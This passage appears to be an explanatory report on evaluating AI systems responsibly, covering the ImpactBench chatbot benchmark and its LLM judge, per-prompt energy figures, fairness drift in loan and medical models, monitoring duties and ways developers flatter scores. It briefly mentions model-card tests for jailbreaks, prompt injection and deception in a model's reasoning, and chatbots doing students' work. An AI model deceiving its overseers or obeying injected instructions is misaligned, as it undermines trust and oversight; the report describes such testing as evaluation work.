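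For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns, so no real users took part. In one example, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose. The learner keeps pressing for an answer and might mention an enrolment deadline on the third turn. The metric tests whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options. Testing ten models on six scenario versions for each of the 809 metrics produced 48,540 conversations.

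The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3% of conversations and often failed by doing the student's work. These figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

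The ranking shifted with the weights. In the main results every conversation counts equally, so a benchmark with more metrics has more influence. One taxonomy of harms supplies 109 of the 349 harm metrics, or 31%. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave every benchmark equal weight, its share fell to 4%:

| Harmful behaviour avoided | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
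|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

On helpful behaviour, Terra led Luna by only 0.2 percentage points, and leaving out either of two large benchmarks reversed their order. A model's overall rank was also a poor guide to its particular strengths. For example, GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of ten on helpful behaviour but first on supporting creativity.

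Unlike RAISE and MIRAI, ImpactBench gives margins of error. Terra's lead over Luna on avoiding harm was 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.8. The interval reflects the choice of metrics but not the variation from running the conversations again.

### Who judges the judge?

A language model decided whether each conversation passed. To check it, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to rate conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's κ adjusts this for agreement by chance:

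κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667

The 0.5 is the chance agreement implied by the two published figures. A κ of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. A majority requires several experts per conversation, and only four metrics had that, so we can probably infer little from the 83.3% about the other 805. On those four metrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, and they agreed least on whether a chatbot had supported learning. When the judge assessed the same 240 conversations three times, its verdict changed at least once in 17.5% of them.

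Another concern is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten candidates. It came second in the main results, behind another OpenAI model. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, both models would benefit. Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company would show whether this happened.

### One letter for 14 categories

The AI Nutrition Label presents the results to the public. On MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, the label has an overall letter and 14 separate ones, seven for avoiding harm and seven for promoting good. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues show the labels of two models next to each other, including these grades:

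| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B− (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Promotes agency | D− | D− |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D− |

A school that looked only at the overall letters would pick Luna, which got an F for learning. VDE's label avoids this problem by having no overall grade. The overall letters also make a difference of 0.02 look important.

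The label can't replace a responsibility profile, because ImpactBench doesn't measure the four dimensions. It comes closest on fairness, with metrics for bias and discrimination. Its seven metrics on environmental information test whether a chatbot describes environmental costs accurately, so a model that used a huge amount of energy could pass them all. ImpactBench also doesn't measure what happens to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that passing a metric for supporting agency doesn't show that anyone became more independent.

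### How much energy does a prompt use?

A bank that buys access to a language model can't measure the model's energy use directly, so it depends on public tests and on what the developer publishes.

The AI Energy Score is a public test that Hugging Face and Salesforce launched with partners in February 2025. It runs each model on 1,000 standard queries for one task, such as answering questions, using the same type of processor. It then awards one to five stars by comparing the model's energy use with that of other models on the task. This makes models comparable within a task, but it is again relative scaling, so a model can lose a star when more efficient models are released. Because the test needs access to the model, outsiders can run it only on open models. Developers of closed models have to run it themselves and submit the results.

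An updated edition in December 2025 added models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models used about 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. Anyone reporting an energy score for a language model therefore has to specify the reasoning setting as well as the model.

Several companies published energy or emissions figures per prompt in 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. In July, Mistral put the emissions of a 400-token answer from its assistant at 1.14 grams of CO₂e. In August, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO₂e.

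Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but its model isn't necessarily 38 times as polluting, because the prompts differ in length and the companies counted different things. Google's figure also accounts for its purchases of clean electricity. At the German grid rate of 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour, its 0.24 watt-hours would cause 0.09 grams of emissions, three times the published figure. Altman didn't explain what OpenAI had counted.

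Even within one company, the energy figure depends on what is counted. Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. Google calculates that counting only the active AI chips would give 0.10 watt-hours.

A median can also leave out most of the energy used. Suppose nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and the tenth, a request for a long analysis, uses 20. The median is 0.2, but the mean is 2.18. A bank that multiplied the median by its number of prompts would underestimate its consumption by a factor of about 11.

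### What developers report

Developers publish a system card or model card with most new models. In 2025, the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both reported fairness results on the BBQ benchmark and tests of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. For something close to explainability, Anthropic tested whether the model's reasoning mentioned planted hints, and OpenAI looked for signs of deception in the reasoning. Neither card gave an energy figure, nor did Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, though it named the type of chip used in training.

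These cards report more on robustness than on sustainability. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likewise found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. According to Stanford HAI, developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and transparency about such models fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

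A bank can fill some of the gaps itself. It can send its chatbot matched questions from men and women, try to trick it with hidden instructions, and check whether the chatbot's explanations help staff predict its answers. But it can't measure the electricity used in another company's data centre, so it would have to ask for that figure before signing the contract.

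## Does a profile still hold once the model is in use?

A profile can become inaccurate even if nobody changes the model. The scores come from one set of test records, one decision threshold and one computer, and all of these can differ once a bank starts using the model. Staff may also overrule some of its decisions.

### Moving the threshold

The loan model from earlier sections approves applicants who score at least 60, and its equalised odds difference is 0.25. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold to 55 because it has more money to lend, or raises it to 65 because it expects a recession. The applicants and their scores stay the same:

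| | Threshold 55 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men who would repay | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 72 of 80 (0.90) | 64 of 80 (0.80) |
| Approved women who would repay | 57 of 60 (0.95) | 54 of 60 (0.90) | 36 of 60 (0.60) |
| Approved men who would default | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 4 of 20 (0.20) |
| Approved women who would default | 22 of 40 (0.55) | 6 of 40 (0.15) | 2 of 40 (0.05) |
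| Equalised odds difference | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 seems to make the model slightly fairer by equalised odds. But the largest gap is now among people who would repay, with the bank turning away 40% of the women and 20% of the men. The gap in approval rates also grows from 0.20 to 0.30.

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, criticise equalised odds for depending on a single threshold. They instead compare how much a medical model benefits different groups across a wide range of thresholds. A bank that expects to change its threshold could likewise publish its fairness gaps at several thresholds.

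### When the applicants change

Some fairness metrics depend on how many people in each group would repay. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's approval rate as

approval rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

where p is the group's base rate. With the threshold at 60, men's approval rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80. Suppose layoffs in a mostly male industry reduce men's base rate from 0.80 to 0.60, while women's stays at 0.60. Men's approval rate falls to 0.70, and only 77% of approved men now repay.

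| | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Precision gap | 0 | 0.13 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One metric improves, one gets worse and one stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalised odds still holds after this kind of change if, within each group, repayers and defaulters each keep the same mix of incomes, debts and credit histories. They also prove that a useful model can't keep approval rates equal when base rates change, unless the changes happen to offset each other. A real recession might also cut the incomes of people who still repay, and then all three metrics could change.

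The bank's own lending can also affect later applicants. *FairSense* (2025) simulated lending and found that a feedback loop widened the gap between two groups until the system violated demographic parity.

### Does fairness carry over to other places and years?

A model's fairness in one place is a poor guide to its fairness in another. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used American Community Survey data to train models in one state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between white and Black people could each rise or fall, even after an adjustment that closed the gap in the training state.

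In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) trained models on Californian data and tested them in 11 other states. Models trained with two existing fairness methods predicted high incomes less often in states with a larger share of white residents. The paper's own method, which trains for a range of population mixes, stayed closest to the intended rate in all 11 states.

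Hospital models have the same problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic (such as age) that they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere were positively but weakly linked. Performance carried over much better than fairness. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), a model under-served patients aged 45 to 64 in one type of intensive care unit and over-served them in another.

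A model's ability to rank patients can also decline. Naderalvojoud and colleagues tested a Stanford model of prolonged opioid use on 397,150 military veterans. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The model had small gaps between groups that were absent in the Stanford data, such as 0.68 for Hispanic and 0.70 for non-Hispanic patients. Retraining on the veterans' data raised the overall area to 0.82, but some of the gaps remained.

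The evidence on changes over time is mixed. Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from 2014 and found that its accuracy fell slightly by 2018, while its demographic parity gap hardly changed. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on veterans' surgeries from 2013 and tracked the models for ten years. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia, and the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three.

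Updating the models didn't reliably help. It brought the readmission gap back to near its original size, slowed the growth of the gap for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. Davis and colleagues triggered the updates by monitoring patients as a whole, which is the usual practice. The unchanged pneumonia model also shows how an average can hide drift. Its accuracy gap widened, but its calibration gap narrowed because its probabilities became less reliable for men.

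Fairness can also change while every decision stays fixed. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property-tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, where cheaper homes had high valuations relative to their sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had a valuation about 27% lower relative to its price. Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and the difference shrank to about 23% before the county revised any valuations.

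The county's new machine-learning model roughly halved this kind of unfairness in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu attributes much of the difference to the housing market, so an evaluator who studied only one area could have wrongly credited or blamed the model for the effects of changing house prices.

### Energy use and human review

A model that uses less energy in training than another can use more overall after enough decisions, as in the earlier example. A sustainability score can therefore go out of date if the bank uses the model more than expected or moves it to different hardware.

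A plug-in meter can measure the actual consumption. Fischer notes that a basic one costs less than €10, but such meters usually can't export their readings, so somebody may have to point a camera at the display. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared software estimates with metered energy. CodeCarbon's estimates were 80% to 102% of the metered amount, and those of three other tools were 13% to 85%. Some of those tools try to count only the program's share of the machine's energy. A bank that rents its computers can't install a meter and has to rely on estimates or the supplier's figures.

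The profile also leaves out what staff do with the model's answers. At a threshold of 60, the loan model rejects 20 men and 40 women. If loan officers reverse five of the men's rejections and two of the women's, approval rates become 85% for men and 62% for women, and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.23. A fraud filter could have a similar effect if it stopped more applications from one group. But human review doesn't always change the result. In Cook County, Liu found that the improvement in Chicago was nearly the same after owners had appealed their valuations.

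### What continuous measurement takes

The bank can calculate approval rates immediately, but it may wait years to learn who repays. It never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating current fairness gaps from new applications and older repayment records. Their method relies on the same assumption as their proof, so it may fail in a recession, when the bank most needs it.

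Missing data is another problem. If many applicants leave the gender field blank and the model rejects them unusually often, the gender gap measured among the remaining applicants will be misleading.

Small groups make every estimate uncertain. In the bank's test, the false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.15 come from only 20 men and 40 women. The gap of 0.25 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.24, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5. With ten times as many applicants, the margin would be about 0.08.

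Some metrics can be imprecise even on a large dataset, because they use only a few of the records. Davis and colleagues first tested their models on about 34,000 surgeries, but few of these were on women, and deaths were rare. The estimated gap between women and men in the share of deaths the model predicted was 0.086, with an interval from −0.225 to 0.215.

One way to handle uncertainty is to report a cautious estimate. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest unfairness that could occur if the population differed slightly from the sample. In 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 credit records each, this figure was typically higher than the true unfairness.

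An automatic alarm can add up small changes that would look harmless one at a time. A common method, CUSUM, updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − normal gap − allowance)

Suppose the normal gap is 0.25, the allowance is 0.02 and the alarm sounds above 0.05. Monthly gaps of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.29 give running totals of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, so the alarm sounds in the third month.

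Choosing the alarm level is hard. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested CUSUM on artificial patient data and found that a level tuned on one group of patients failed on another. The same level gave false alarms for some groups and missed real changes in others. They also warn that a clean audit can mean that the model is fair, that the group was too small, or that the test examined the wrong features.

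Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If the bank runs a separate test each month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Statistical methods can control this risk. However, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) notes that an audit procedure can reach more definite verdicts while making more errors, so a bank should sometimes accept an inconclusive result.

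### What Microsoft's dashboard measures

Microsoft offers a responsible AI dashboard for models built on its Azure Machine Learning platform. It compares performance and predictions between groups, finds types of cases with many errors, shows which features influenced a decision, and generates counterfactuals. The fairness measurements come from Fairlearn.

The dashboard covers explainability and fairness well, but Microsoft's list of its components includes no energy measurement or adversarial attacks. The dashboard is mainly for people who review a model before release. It requires users to reduce their data to 5,000 records or fewer. If 2% of applicants belong to a minority group, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about 100 members of that group.

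A PDF scorecard accompanies the dashboard. According to Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)*, a product manager can set targets for accuracy and fairness, and the scorecard shows whether the model meets them. The organisation chooses those targets itself, so meeting them doesn't show that an outsider would find the model fair. Microsoft labels the scorecard a preview and doesn't recommend it for production use.

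A separate Azure service monitors models in use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI with Azure* describes alerts for changes in the data, changes in the influence of features, and poor data quality. It mentions no alert for fairness, so a bank would have to schedule that check itself.

### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan and collect performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Deployers have to watch how the systems operate and tell providers about risks. A bank that builds its own loan model has both duties, which will apply from December 2027.

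Liu points out that the Act doesn't specify what result should trigger a review. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification of the system. A recession that widened the gap between men and women wouldn't count as one, because the system would be the same.

Other rules require checks on a fixed schedule. New York City requires an outside bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. Colorado's 2024 law required yearly impact assessments, but its 2026 replacement dropped them. Liu argues that evaluators should instead repeat an audit when the market changes. A bank, for example, could run a new fairness test whenever repayment rates for men and women diverge by a set amount.

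### Raising a score without improving the model

Developers who choose their own tests can make a model look better. The table uses results from earlier sections and the threshold example:

| Choice | Less flattering result | More flattering result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute, in ComplAI's loan test | 49.80% for gender and marital status together | 72.50% for gender alone |
| Attack, on one network-intrusion model | 89.2% of predictions changed | 0% changed |
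| Comparison models, for MIRAI's transformer on Census Income | total of 0.570 | 0.768 after adding a far more expensive model (recalculated) |
| Threshold, in the loan example | equalised odds difference of 0.25 at 60 | 0.05 at 55 |

The definition of the outcome also matters. Ding and colleagues examined the Adult income dataset, which hundreds of fairness papers have used. Models trained on it predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, when few women or Black people did. A simple model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. It seemed to serve those groups best, but predicting "no" for them was nearly always correct. Most researchers inherited this cut-off, so the choice of outcome can make a model look better without anyone intending it.

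### Which safeguards help?

Most of the evidence for safeguards comes from cases where they exposed a problem. It doesn't show how often they lead developers to build better models.

A fixed protocol names the groups, threshold, attack and comparison models before anyone sees the results. This would prevent every choice in the table above. But developers can still tune a model to a test they know in advance. This is risky because making the X-ray models fairer on the Boston images sometimes made them less fair elsewhere. A protocol therefore works better if it includes data the developer has never seen.

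Outside assessors can provide such data. Roy and colleagues cite an independent test of a sepsis model that many American hospitals used. The model separated sick from healthy patients much less well than its developer had reported and missed a large share of sepsis cases. A 2024 court settlement also requires the tenant-screening company SafeRent to have a third party validate any new score before using it. But an outside audit can go out of date as quickly as the developer's own.

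Publishing raw metrics lets readers check a score themselves. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* reports an injury-risk model with an equalised odds difference of only 0.0005 between girls and boys. The researchers also reported that the model found none of the high-risk athletes in either group, and warned that the small gap was not evidence of fairness. Readers can likewise see from RAISE's published metrics that its fairness score leaves out two of the six.

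Publishing counts as well as rates would also help, because a reader can work out the margin of error from "8 of 20 men and 6 of 40 women" but not from "a gap of 0.25".
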